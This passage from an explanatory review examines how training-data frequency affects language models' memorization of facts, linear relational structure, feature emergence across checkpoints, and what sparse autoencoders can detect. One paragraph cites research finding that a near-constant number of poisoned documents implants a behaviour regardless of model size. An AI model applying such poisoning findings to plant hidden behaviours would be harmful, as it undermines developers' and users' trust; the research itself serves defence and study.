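Other experiments found learning at low exposure counts. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models with 360 million parameters whose training data included invented facts. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The curve was roughly logarithmic, with no long flat stretch at the start. Multiple-choice questions are easier than the biography test, since a vague association may be enough to pick the right option.

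The choice of measure also mattered in Wei and colleagues' work. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the loss on inserted Wikipedia passages showed signs of memorization after 4 exposures, but word-for-word recall appeared only after 16. *LensLapse* (2026) gives a small example with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". "Paris" was never the top prediction in models with 14 and 70 million parameters. In one with 160 million, it ranked first at step 32,000 but third by the end of training. Judged by their top prediction at the end of training, all three models failed, but the final probability of "Paris" rose with model size, from 0.0012 to 0.0028 to 0.022.

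These cases show that a pass-or-fail test can hide early learning. But this doesn't explain the biography results, because the jump also appeared in the loss and the smaller model was still near chance after 3,000 exposures. Competition from other text could explain some of the difference, since a small set of inserted facts may appear often enough to exceed the threshold from the start.

### Counts against rates

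Wei and colleagues tested count and rate separately by inserting the same passages the same number of times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models trained on the larger corpus, where the rate was five times lower, memorized less on nearly every test. This suggests that memorization depends more on rate than on count.

Their biographies also allow a rough check on the threshold. In the table above, the 410-million-parameter model starts to learn a fact at about 2.6 appearances per billion tokens. The measured exponent implies a threshold of about 0.09 per billion for a model with 8 billion parameters, or nine appearances in 100 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues trained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens. After 16 appearances of an inserted biography, it filled in details almost perfectly if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but did much worse if the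 prompt contained only the name. The two studies used different text and tests, so the agreement could be partly luck.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that roughly the same number of documents can implant a behaviour in models of very different sizes. This suggests that the number of documents matters more than their share of the training data.

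However, a rate threshold can look like a constant count when larger models also train on more data. If the number of training tokens grows in proportion to M and the threshold rate falls as 1/M¹·¹⁵², the necessary count falls only as 1/M⁰·¹⁵². A model ten times larger would then need about 30% fewer exposures, so the count could easily look constant. Researchers can tell the two apart by keeping the model the same and changing only the amount of other text, as Wei and colleagues did.

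### Getting a fact over the threshold

Increasing facts' share of the training text can teach a model more of them, but it leaves less room for everything else. When Gu and colleagues raised the share of biographies to 30% in the 410-million-parameter model's training text, the model's average score on five general benchmarks fell by 2.1 points, and it had still stored none of the biographies.

The model learned more when some of the facts were discarded. With a share of 20%, it learned nothing when all 1.28 million biographies were kept, while keeping 720,000 of them gave the 39.8% in the table. The benchmark score fell by only 1.1 points. A threshold in rate explains this, since each remaining biography appears more often and can cross the threshold, whereas the amount of useful text alone would not.

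The other remedy is to write the facts more compactly. Gu and colleagues collected the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, with ten paraphrases of each. They then added short lines containing only a name, birth date and occupation, without changing the total share of biographical text. Because a short line uses few tokens, the same share could hold many more mentions of each fact.

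Adding short lines amounting to 10% of the original biographical text roughly doubled how often each fact appeared, and a model with 410 million parameters learned four times as many birth dates. At 30%, the facts appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. The test prompts were ordinary sentences, so the model had learned more than the short format. A twentyfold gain from a threefold increase in frequency is hard to reconcile with a slow logarithmic rise, and shows that steep transitions can also occur with real biographies.

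A few extra documents late in training may not be enough for a model to store a fact. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examined models that continued training on new documents about known entities. Gains were small and short-lived for entities that had been rare in the original training data, and for some of them, no model ever learned the new facts.

### From random facts to concepts

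Most of the evidence for sharp jumps comes from small models. Gu and colleagues also found jumps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but those runs used only one or two billion tokens and at most 20,000 biographies. They did not repeat most experiments with different random seeds because training was too expensive.

The facts were unusual because they didn't predict each other. An invented person's birthplace doesn't help predict their university or employer, so the model has to store every value separately. Real facts are often related, and a politician's birthplace, for example, is a good clue to their nationality. Gu and colleagues expect transitions to be less apparent in mixed data such as Wikipedia, where some knowledge is much harder to learn than the rest, but they still expect individual facts to have thresholds.

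A concept may need far less exposure than a fact. In the derivation, each stored bit of a fact reduces loss by one bit whenever the fact comes up. Recognizing that a passage is about the Byzantine Empire can make dozens of its words easier to predict, such as "Constantinople" and "emperor". If each bit used to store the concept reduces loss by ten bits per passage, the concept's threshold rate is ten times lower than a random fact's. The empire also comes up far more often than the year it lost Syria, so a model could represent the empire well without having stored that date. However, linear structure may have its own threshold.

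## Frequency and the formation of linear representations

A language model takes dozens of nonlinear steps to get from "France" to "Paris", and those steps could treat every country differently. For some relations, though, a single linear map gives nearly the same answers as the full model, whatever the subject. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such maps form mainly for relations that appear often in the training text.

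### Turning a relation into a linear map

Researchers call the map a linear relational embedding (LRE). Hernandez and colleagues worked out in 2024 how to extract one from a transformer. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is". Let s be the activation at the last token of "France" in a middle layer, and let o be the activation at the end of the prompt after the last layer, which the model converts into "Paris". All the computation in between is a function, o = F(s). Close to a particular country sᵢ, that function is roughly linear:

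F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

Jᵢ is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in o would change if each number in s rose slightly. An approximation made at France might be useless for Kenya. To get one map for the whole relation, the researchers average over eight countries:

W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

o ≈ βWs + b

The averaged map tends to underestimate how strongly the output depends on the country, and the number β corrects for this. Researchers tune β and the choice of layer, but everything else comes from the model's derivatives at eight countries. If the map also works for other countries, the model must treat them in much the same way. Merullo and colleagues found that eight examples the model answers wrongly give as good a map as eight it answers correctly.

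Two scores measure how good an LRE is. Faithfulness is the share of countries for which the map and the model give the same top answer, right or wrong. Causality measures whether the map can be used to change the model's answer. To make the model give Tokyo as the capital of France, the researchers run the map backwards:

s′ = s + W⁺(o_Japan − o_France)

W⁺, a pseudoinverse of W, gives a small change in s that should produce the desired change in o. Merullo and colleagues replace s with s′, run the remaining layers, and check whether the answer switches to Tokyo. Causality is the share of such edits that work. They prefer it to faithfulness because, early in training, a model may give almost the same answer to every question, and any map can score high on faithfulness by imitating that.

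In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested the two parts of the map, βWs and b, on 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. Their LRE for capitals got 12 of the 22 right. It still named 12 capitals when they replaced its βWs with the same term from the LRE for largest cities, but it named none when they used b alone. So b mostly determines that the answer should be a capital, while Ws determines which country it belongs to.

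### Counting co-occurrences

Merullo and colleagues needed models whose training text is public, so they chose OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters. They started with 25 factual relations, such as a company's headquarters or a person's mother, and dropped the one linking landmarks to continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica.

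They estimated how often a fact was mentioned by counting how often its subject and object occur in the same training sequence, the stretch of text a model processes at once. For the OLMo models, they searched for about 10,000 names in the batches the models had trained on, which held about two trillion tokens. This gave exact counts at each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. For GPT-J, they had only totals for the whole dataset.

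Causality correlated more strongly with a relation's average number of subject-object co-occurrences (0.82) than with how often its subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) appear. Training text that mentions a subject and its object together, such as "France" and "Paris", apparently helps a model most.

Merullo and colleagues call a relation nearly perfectly linear if its causality is above 0.9. Average causality exceeded that level for relations with more than roughly 1,000 co-occurrences per fact in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The timing of the co-occurrences didn't seem to matter. Relations that had already passed the co-occurrence threshold after 41 billion tokens of training usually had a good LRE by then.

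### How much of a threshold is it?

These counts are averages over all the facts in a relation, so an average of 1,000 doesn't mean that each fact needs 1,000 exposures. If one pair of names co-occurs 90,100 times and 99 other pairs co-occur 100 times each, the average is 1,000, although 99% of the pairs are far below it. The frequencies of country names also vary widely. According to *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, China appears 441 million times in the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, and Luxembourg 6.8 million times.

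The 0.9 cut-off also creates a frequency threshold by itself, since any score that rises with frequency has to cross 0.9 somewhere. The study's abstract says that linear representations form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above these counts, so some must form below them. The claim in its conclusion that lower frequencies won't yield an LRE is therefore too strong. A high count seems nearly sufficient for a linear map, but it isn't necessary.

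Another result suggests that linearity varies by degree. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to estimate how often a name appears in a language model's training data. Its inputs were the LRE scores and the language model's accuracy and log-probability for the right answer. On relations the forest hadn't trained on, about 70% of its estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count, about 30 percentage points more than without the LRE scores. If linear structure simply appeared at 1,000 co-occurrences, the scores could indicate little more than whether a relation was above or below that threshold.

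The method also worked to some extent on a model it wasn't fitted on. When fitted on OLMo-7B and applied to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of objects, compared with 42% when using only accuracy and log-probability. It could therefore give outsiders a rough idea of what is in a secret training set, but it can also be badly wrong. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times, but the method estimated 5,826 occurrences when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. It was also hardly better than guessing the average at estimating how often two names occur together, which is the quantity that correlates best with causality.

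Rohweder and colleagues retested the link in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, and found it weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness across 28 relations. This figure isn't directly comparable to Merullo and colleagues' because they used causality, which is a more reliable score than faithfulness, and a different type of correlation. Still, at 0.46, much of the variation in faithfulness could have other causes.

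Rohweder and colleagues favour an explanation based on the words a model associates with a name. They used the prompt "France is known for" to estimate which words the model associates with France before it has read any question, and scored the answer by how high it ranked among them. This score had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, even though it is calculated without using the relation. The LRE for capitals, which are among the things countries are known for, matched the model 87.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the LRE for people's fathers, which few people are known for.

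Frequency could still be the underlying cause. If training text often mentions Paris together with France, a model will probably come to associate the two strongly, and that association may then make the relation linear. Rohweder and colleagues may have measured this intermediate step.

Tokenization also affects the scores, because both studies check only the first token of each answer. In the list of universities that people attended, 29 of the 69 names begin with "University". The model answered with that word for 54 of 91 people. An LRE can match all 54 answers without identifying any university, which makes the relation look more linear than it is.

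### Knowing the constellation without a linear map

A model can know facts without representing them in a clean linear structure. For example, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples in the prompt, but the LRE's causality was only 44%. On average, a star and its constellation co-occurred about 21 times in the whole training set.

One explanation is that the model stores each star's constellation separately. Its layers could retrieve "Boötes" for Arcturus and "Lyra" for Vega through unrelated computations, which would produce correct answers but no shared map. With more exposure, training might replace the separate entries with a common structure. But among the 24 relations, only those linking stars to constellations and products to companies had accuracy far above their causality, so generalizing from them would be risky.

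The stars' names may also be responsible. One star on the list is "rho01 Cnc", where Cnc is the astronomers' abbreviation for the constellation Cancer. A model that knows the abbreviation can work out the constellation without memorizing anything about the star, so a count of texts containing both "rho01 Cnc" and "Cancer" will miss most of the relevant evidence. Rohweder and colleagues found that, without any examples, the same name evokes "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing" in OLMo 3. The examples in the prompt should help the model avoid that mistake, so it is unclear how much the confusion lowers causality.

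Some of the shortfall could come from the method. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) points out that estimating the Jacobian introduces its own errors, and proposes a different linearity probe that is trained directly. A causality of 44% is therefore a lower limit on how linear the relation might look with a better estimate.

Whether a concept is represented linearly affects how easily it can be changed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that a model's activations encode only nonlinearly. Steering with the difference between average activations has no effect on these concepts, because that difference doesn't point in a direction that affects the output. Across 25 pairs of contrasting concepts, a score for linear accessibility predicted how strongly steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. A model could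 therefore represent a rare concept, and even use it, while the simplest way of steering that concept fails.

### Changing the training text

Merullo and colleagues don't claim that co-occurrence causes linearity, because testing this would have required training new models on altered text. Frequent relations may also differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, countries have short, unambiguous names, while many stars don't.

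In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) altered the training text, but they measured accuracy rather than linearity. They took early checkpoints of the OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters and picked facts that each model had learned in the next few hundred training steps. Then they repeated those steps with some documents replaced. Removing every document that contained both a fact's subject and its object lowered accuracy on the chosen facts but barely changed accuracy on others. Moving such documents from later in training to earlier made the model learn the facts sooner.

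Co-occurrence is therefore only a partial cause of learning. When Nadkarni and colleagues removed all the co-occurrences from that stretch of training, accuracy was still 31 to 67 points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. Accuracy fell to that baseline only when they removed every document that mentioned either name, which meant replacing 17 to 44% of the text. Co-occurrences in earlier batches probably account for some of the accuracy that remained after the first removal. Documents that mention France without Paris may also help, perhaps by improving the representation of France to which the model attaches its capital.

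*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, from November 2026, changed frequencies from the start of training. It trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of text and varied the share of sentences that correctly state which of two countries is larger. To find out how a model chose its answers, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted them from which country the text mentions more often, which comes first in the question, and which is really larger.

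| Share of comparison sentences | What the model's answers depend on by the end |
|---|---|
| 0% | Position in the question |
| 0.01% | Position in the question |
| 0.1% | Increasingly on true size, from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Mainly on true size, from within the first 1,000 steps |

In all four cases, the models went through an early phase of choosing the country mentioned more often. This phase peaked at about step 200 and was over by step 1,000. When the researchers evened out the frequencies so that the text mentioned small countries about as often as large ones, the early phase became much weaker and models learned the correct comparison sooner.

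This looks like a threshold somewhere between 0.01% and 0.1%, and the researchers connect it with the jumps in the biography experiments of Gu and colleagues. However, neighbouring settings differ tenfold, which is too coarse to show how sharp the change is. Because the total amount of text was fixed, the amount of comparison text also rose with its share, from roughly 110,000 tokens to 1.1 million, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also measures how a model uses its knowledge of countries, which may not match how that knowledge is arranged inside the model.

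### Sudden or gradual onset

Saved checkpoints make it possible to watch features appear during training, but comparing them is difficult. If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, entry 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with entry 500 in the next. A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for all checkpoints together:

z = ReLU(U₁h₁ + U₂h₂ + … + b)

ĥₜ = Dₜz + cₜ

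Here hₜ is the activation that checkpoint t produces for a given piece of text. All checkpoints share the list z, but each has its own decoder Dₜ. If a feature doesn't exist yet at a checkpoint, its column in Dₜ shrinks almost to zero. The length of the column therefore tracks the feature's strength across checkpoints.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present at random initialization and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. Before that, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Once formed, features usually lasted, though their directions continued to rotate.

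Ge and colleagues found that some features appeared abruptly and others gradually. Features that respond to the previous token appeared early, mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that detect a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31). Late in training, the checkpoints were nearly 14,000 steps apart, or roughly 28 billion tokens, so a feature that grew steadily over 5,000 steps would look as if it had appeared all at once.

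Most features start near step 1,000, which suggests that the model as a whole has to reach a certain stage first. If each concept instead needed a fixed number of exposures, a concept ten times rarer than another should start ten times later, and onsets would be spread across the whole of training. But a crosscoder's dictionary mostly contains common patterns, and rare concepts may well start later. Ge and colleagues also tracked training steps rather than exposures to each concept.

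Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to find out which features a model relies on to make verbs agree with their subjects. They estimated how much each feature contributes to the right answer at three checkpoints, then expressed the contributions as shares that add up to one. These are some of the results for Pythia-1B:

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
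|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy rose from chance (about 50%) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then levelled off. The features behind it kept changing for the rest of training, from detectors of particular word fragments to detectors of whole grammatical classes. A model's representation of a concept may therefore become more general long after the model starts giving the right answers.

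The representation can also improve before the model's answers do. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same grammatical skill in Pythia-410M. A linear probe for whether the upcoming verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, while the model's own choices between correct and incorrect sentences did so around step 1,400.

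They also measured how much of the training signal was concentrated on each of 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of named entity, by calculating the share of the loss gradient that lay along the directions the probe used. They compared this share with the shares for random directions and for a probe for meaningless labels. The share peaked before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. When timing was instead defined by when half of the total had accumulated, the gradient share came first for only four concepts in each model. The share peaked more than once in about 45% of the curves for individual layers, so the training signal seems to concentrate again on many concepts after the probe can already read them.

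*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for features in several subject areas and found clear thresholds in training time and model size, though these could come from the autoencoders rather than the models. Together, the checkpoint studies suggest that some features form quickly, while many develop slowly before behavioural tests detect any change.

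### Counts or rates?

Merullo and colleagues' results seem to depend on how many times a model has seen a fact, while in the biography experiments the rate of exposure determined the outcome. Neither a count threshold nor a rate threshold alone explains both results. The rate stays constant throughout training on a fixed mixture, so it can't by itself explain why a relation becomes linear halfway through. But a model also failed to learn biographies that each appeared about 3,000 times, which a count threshold alone can't explain.

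The two results are compatible if the rate determines whether a model learns something in a reasonable time and the count determines when. We can check whether the numbers are consistent with this by converting the counts into rates. The last column gives the biography threshold, about 2.6 appearances per billion tokens, scaled to the size of each OLMo model using the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured.

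| Model | Co-occurrences needed | Per billion tokens, if reached at 41 billion | Per billion tokens, if reached at 2 trillion | Scaled biography threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1,000 | 24 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,000 | 98 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

A relation that reaches the necessary count only at the end of training still appears at about five times the scaled rate threshold in the larger model and twice the threshold in the smaller one. Merullo and colleagues may therefore have found a count threshold because every relation that could reach it was already frequent enough to be learned. Counts also mattered in the biography experiments, where the smaller model needed hundreds of appearances of each biography even above the threshold rate.

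The calculation assumes that a trend from small models continues in larger ones, that random facts are comparable to real ones, and that every fact in a relation is as common as the average. It also doesn't fit the results for stars. Their 21 co-occurrences in two trillion tokens amount to about 0.01 per billion, a tenth of the scaled threshold, yet OLMo-7B usually knows the constellation. Clues in the stars' names could explain this, since the biography threshold applies only to facts that a model can't infer from anything else.

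A direct test would mix the same number of examples of an invented relation into different amounts of other training text, as Wei and colleagues did for memorization, and measure causality at every checkpoint. If only the count matters, causality plotted against the number of co-occurrences should follow the same curve in every mixture. If the rate also matters, causality should rise later in more diluted mixtures and hardly at all below some rate.

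## Which concepts a sparse autoencoder can find

Merullo and colleagues chose which relations to examine before they looked for linear maps. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require researchers to choose concepts in advance, because it learns its dictionary of directions from the model's activations alone. This makes it useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, but the dictionary can omit concepts that are present in the model.

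### One mention in twelve million tokens

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and checked which concepts had a feature. They gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Claude explain what each one responds to. A human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. A feature for mid-20th-century physicists was too broad to count as one for Feynman, though a feature for mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, was barely specific enough.

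One study tested the effect of frequency on 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. It used names with few other meanings and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Chemical elements that appeared often almost always had an entry in an SAE's dictionary, while those that appeared rarely or not at all lacked one. The chance of having an entry followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of frequency, and the curve rose at roughly the same frequency in all four categories.

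Larger dictionaries had entries for rarer concepts. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having an entry if its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of alive entries (those that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens).

| Entries | Dead | Alive | 50% point: slightly rarer than one mention in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.0 million tokens |
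| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains the role of frequency with a simple model. Suppose a feature is present in a fraction p of tokens. Each time it appears, it adds 1 to the loss if the dictionary has no entry for it, and only a small sparsity penalty λ if it has one. An entry therefore lowers the average loss by p(1 − λ), so the best dictionary with N entries covers the N most frequent features. Rare facts were left out for a similar reason in the biography experiments of Gu and colleagues, but the limit there was the language model's capacity rather than the size of the autoencoder's dictionary.

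If the pattern continues, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion alive entries, roughly 85 times as many as the largest dictionary had. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the encoder and decoder would hold about 8 trillion parameters. Training computation grows with the number of entries times the amount of text. Templeton and colleagues expect the text to grow in proportion to the entries if each concept has to appear a fixed number of times. On that assumption, 85 times as many entries would take about 7,000 times as much computation.

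The cut-off is approximate. Templeton and colleagues searched for each name with a space on either side, which counts the verb "lead" as the metal and misses any name followed by a comma. An entry that fires on one token in 12 million also has a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of ten million tokens, so some of the entries counted as dead may just be rare. An entry for an obscure element could also fail the test if its written explanation was only "chemical elements".

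### Missing from the dictionary or missing from the model

The cut-off differed by a factor of about eleven between the smallest and largest dictionaries, although all three dictionaries described the same model. Concepts that had an entry only in the largest dictionary were therefore in the model even though the smaller dictionaries missed them.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest sparse autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on it had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They take this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they found.

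That is probably right, but the model's ability to list the boroughs doesn't prove that it has a direction for each one. As Templeton and colleagues point out, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to identify New York City. The model might represent Barnet in the same way, as a combination of outer London, north London and local government. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would not need an entry for Barnet.

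Reconstruction errors are separate evidence that dictionaries leave out things the model uses. The three dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of such errors by replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. With the best SAEs of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Some of that loss may occur because the SAE has no entries for rare concepts, and some because it gets the strength of common ones wrong.

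The cut-off is far above the frequencies in the study of linear relations. In OLMo-7B, relations were nearly perfectly linear above about 1,000 co-occurrences per fact, which over 2 trillion training tokens is one in 2 billion. The largest dictionary's cut-off is about 170 times more frequent than that. But the two figures measure different things:

- A co-occurrence needs both names of a pair, and each name by itself may be thousands of times more common.
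- The 1,000 is an average over all the facts in a relation, while the SAE cut-off applies to single concepts.
- Merullo and colleagues counted exposures of the model. Templeton and colleagues measured a rate in text that stands in for the SAE's training data.

The comparison therefore can't show that Claude 3 Sonnet has clean directions for concepts 170 times rarer than the cut-off, but it suggests that a dictionary's cut-off is a poor guide to how rare a concept can be before the model itself has no structure for it.

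Templeton and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained the SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training data, so an element that was rare in one was also rare in the other. A missing entry could therefore mean that the element was too rare for the SAE to give it an entry, or too rare for the model to form a direction for it.

Whether an SAE finds a concept could depend on how often the concept appears in the model's training data, in the SAE's training text, or in both. To separate these effects, researchers could train several small models on corpora that differ only in how often they mention a set of invented towns, then train SAEs on each model using text that mentions the towns at different rates. If only the SAE's text matters, towns mentioned equally often in that text will be equally likely to get a dictionary entry in every model. If the model's training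 data matters too, towns that appeared in it only ten times should lack an entry even when the SAE's text mentions them often.

### Splitting and absorption

If each entry went to the next most common word, 12 million entries would cover much rarer words than they do. In an idealized language that follows Zipf's law and has 12 million words and names, only about 700,000 of them would occur more often than once in 12 million tokens, a number equal to 6% of the alive entries. The remaining entries must represent other things, such as grammar, code, phrases, abstract ideas or finer versions of concepts that already have an entry.

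When a larger dictionary divides a concept among several finer entries, researchers call it feature splitting. The smallest of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Splitting makes it harder to say which entry stands for the concept. Not all the extra entries come from splitting, though. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake entries with no counterpart in the corresponding part of the smallest one.

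A sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary can be harder to use, at least for images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched dictionary entries to attributes that people had labeled in pictures, then made pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute, such as whether a bird's belly was striped or plain. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their matched entries tended to respond less reliably when only that attribute changed. Medium-sized dictionaries offered the best compromise.

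In feature absorption, a general entry stops firing in some of the cases it should cover because a more specific entry fires instead. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of India and Asia. Every passage about India is also about Asia, so a dictionary can learn one entry for India and another for Asia except India, and then only one entry has to fire on a passage about India instead of two. Someone who used the Asia entry to find passages about Asia would then miss the ones about India.

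The SAE's sparsity penalty favors folding a general concept into the entry for a more specific one. Suppose a batch contains ten tokens that begin with S, one of which is "short". The direction for "starts with S" has strength 3 on all ten tokens, and "short" also has a perpendicular direction with strength 4. The SAE can represent "short" with two entries, with strengths 3 and 4, or with a single entry that points along the sum of the two directions, with strength √(3² + 4²) = 5.

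| | Separate entries | "short" absorbs the S |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" fires | 3 on ten tokens | 3 on nine tokens |
| "short" fires | 4 on one token | 5 on one token |
| Sum of all firing | 34 | 32 |
| Entries needed for "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the SAE favors absorption whether it penalizes the sum of its activations or limits how many entries may fire. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any pair of strengths and adds a penalty computed across the whole batch. For each of two entries, the penalty takes the square root of the sum of squared activations, then adds the two results. In the example, the penalty is √90 + 4 ≈ 13.5 for separate entries and √81 + 5 = 14 for absorption, so it favors separate entries. It also has a weight that rises with the cosine between the two directions, so that it doesn't affect unrelated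 entries.

Researchers usually measure absorption with first letters, because these are easy to check. They train a probe for each letter, find the SAE entry that best matches it, and look for tokens that the probe classifies correctly but that don't activate the entry. A token counts as absorbed if it instead activates another entry that points partly along the probe's direction. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, Jin and colleagues' penalty lowered the average absorption rate from 0.19 to 0.07. Another design, which uses nested dictionaries, lowered it to 0.04, but with slightly worse reconstructions. The rate also varies a lot between models. With standard SAEs, it was 0.15 in Llama-3-8B and under 0.01 in Qwen3-8B.

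Jin and colleagues also tested whether rare features would be absorbed more, because a penalty computed over a batch is weak for features that hardly appear in it. They found no such pattern when they compared absorption with frequency for the 26 letters. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, no higher than those of common letters such as C and S. If anything, absorption rose slightly with frequency. The rank correlation of 0.40 was barely statistically significant, and the ordinary correlation of 0.30 was not significant.

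A slight rise makes sense because many words that begin with S are common enough to have their own dictionary entries, which can then absorb the letter, while few words that begin with X are. Similarly, if a dictionary had an entry for India but none for Bhutan, its entry for Asia would fail to activate on texts about India but would activate on texts about Bhutan. But the test provides little evidence about a concept that appears once in ten million tokens, because even uncommon first letters are far more frequent than that. Roughly one English word in 500 begins with Q, which is thousands of times the largest dictionary's cut-off frequency.

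SAEs can also miss common concepts for other reasons. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that absorption grows as SAEs become wider and sparser. In one standard type of SAE, when fewer than about 50 entries fired at a time, the entries that best matched a letter fired on only 9 to 70% of its tokens, and no other entry absorbed the rest. Those SAEs had no entry for the letter, even though it was common in the text.

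### Common features that use up many entries

In their simple model, Michaud and colleagues assume that one entry is enough for each feature. But some features occupy more than one dimension. The language model may arrange a feature's values around a circle or on a curved surface (a manifold). An SAE can cover a circle with a few entries or tile it with dozens, each firing on a short arc. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, finer tiling kept lowering the loss slightly.

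These small gains can outweigh a rare concept. Suppose a manifold is active on 10% of tokens and its loss falls with the number of entries n as n^(−0.1). One more entry then lowers the average loss by about

0.1 × 0.1 / n^(1.1)

A dictionary entry for a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens lowers the loss by at most 1/12,000,000. Each new entry for the common manifold lowers the loss by more than that until the manifold has about 41,000 entries. A few common manifolds could therefore use up much of a dictionary before rare concepts got any entries.

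Tiling uses most of the entries in a large dictionary when β is smaller than α, where the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^(1+α) and the loss on a manifold tiled by n entries falls as n^(−β). The number of features with at least one entry then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the size of the dictionary. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger would find about 5.4 times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case where only the most common feature was a manifold on which finer tiling kept reducing the loss. In that simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

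Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and some of their results suggest not. The tiling happened when all points on the manifold had the same strength. When they let the strength vary, which is more realistic, the loss levelled off after about two entries per dimension. Heavy tiling should also produce many entries that point in almost the same direction, but they found at most about a hundred entries with such close neighbours in published dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. In the one dictionary where they examined these neighbours, all of them were dead.

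### Changing the dictionary's text

If an SAE learns entries for whatever is common in its training text, researchers can change which concepts it finds by changing that text. For example, if a physics term appears once in ten million tokens of web text, and only in the thousandth of that text that is about physics, it appears once in 10,000 tokens of physics text. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with 16,000 alive entries trained on physics text would be more likely than not to include the term.

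Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, built specialized dictionaries on this idea. They took an existing SAE for Gemma-2b with 16,384 entries and used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to search the SAE's original web training corpus for similar text. They then continued training the SAE on the 13.9 million tokens they found. Searching by meaning, with text embeddings, worked better than matching words. The word-matching version did reasonably well on physics papers but poorly on physics text in another format.

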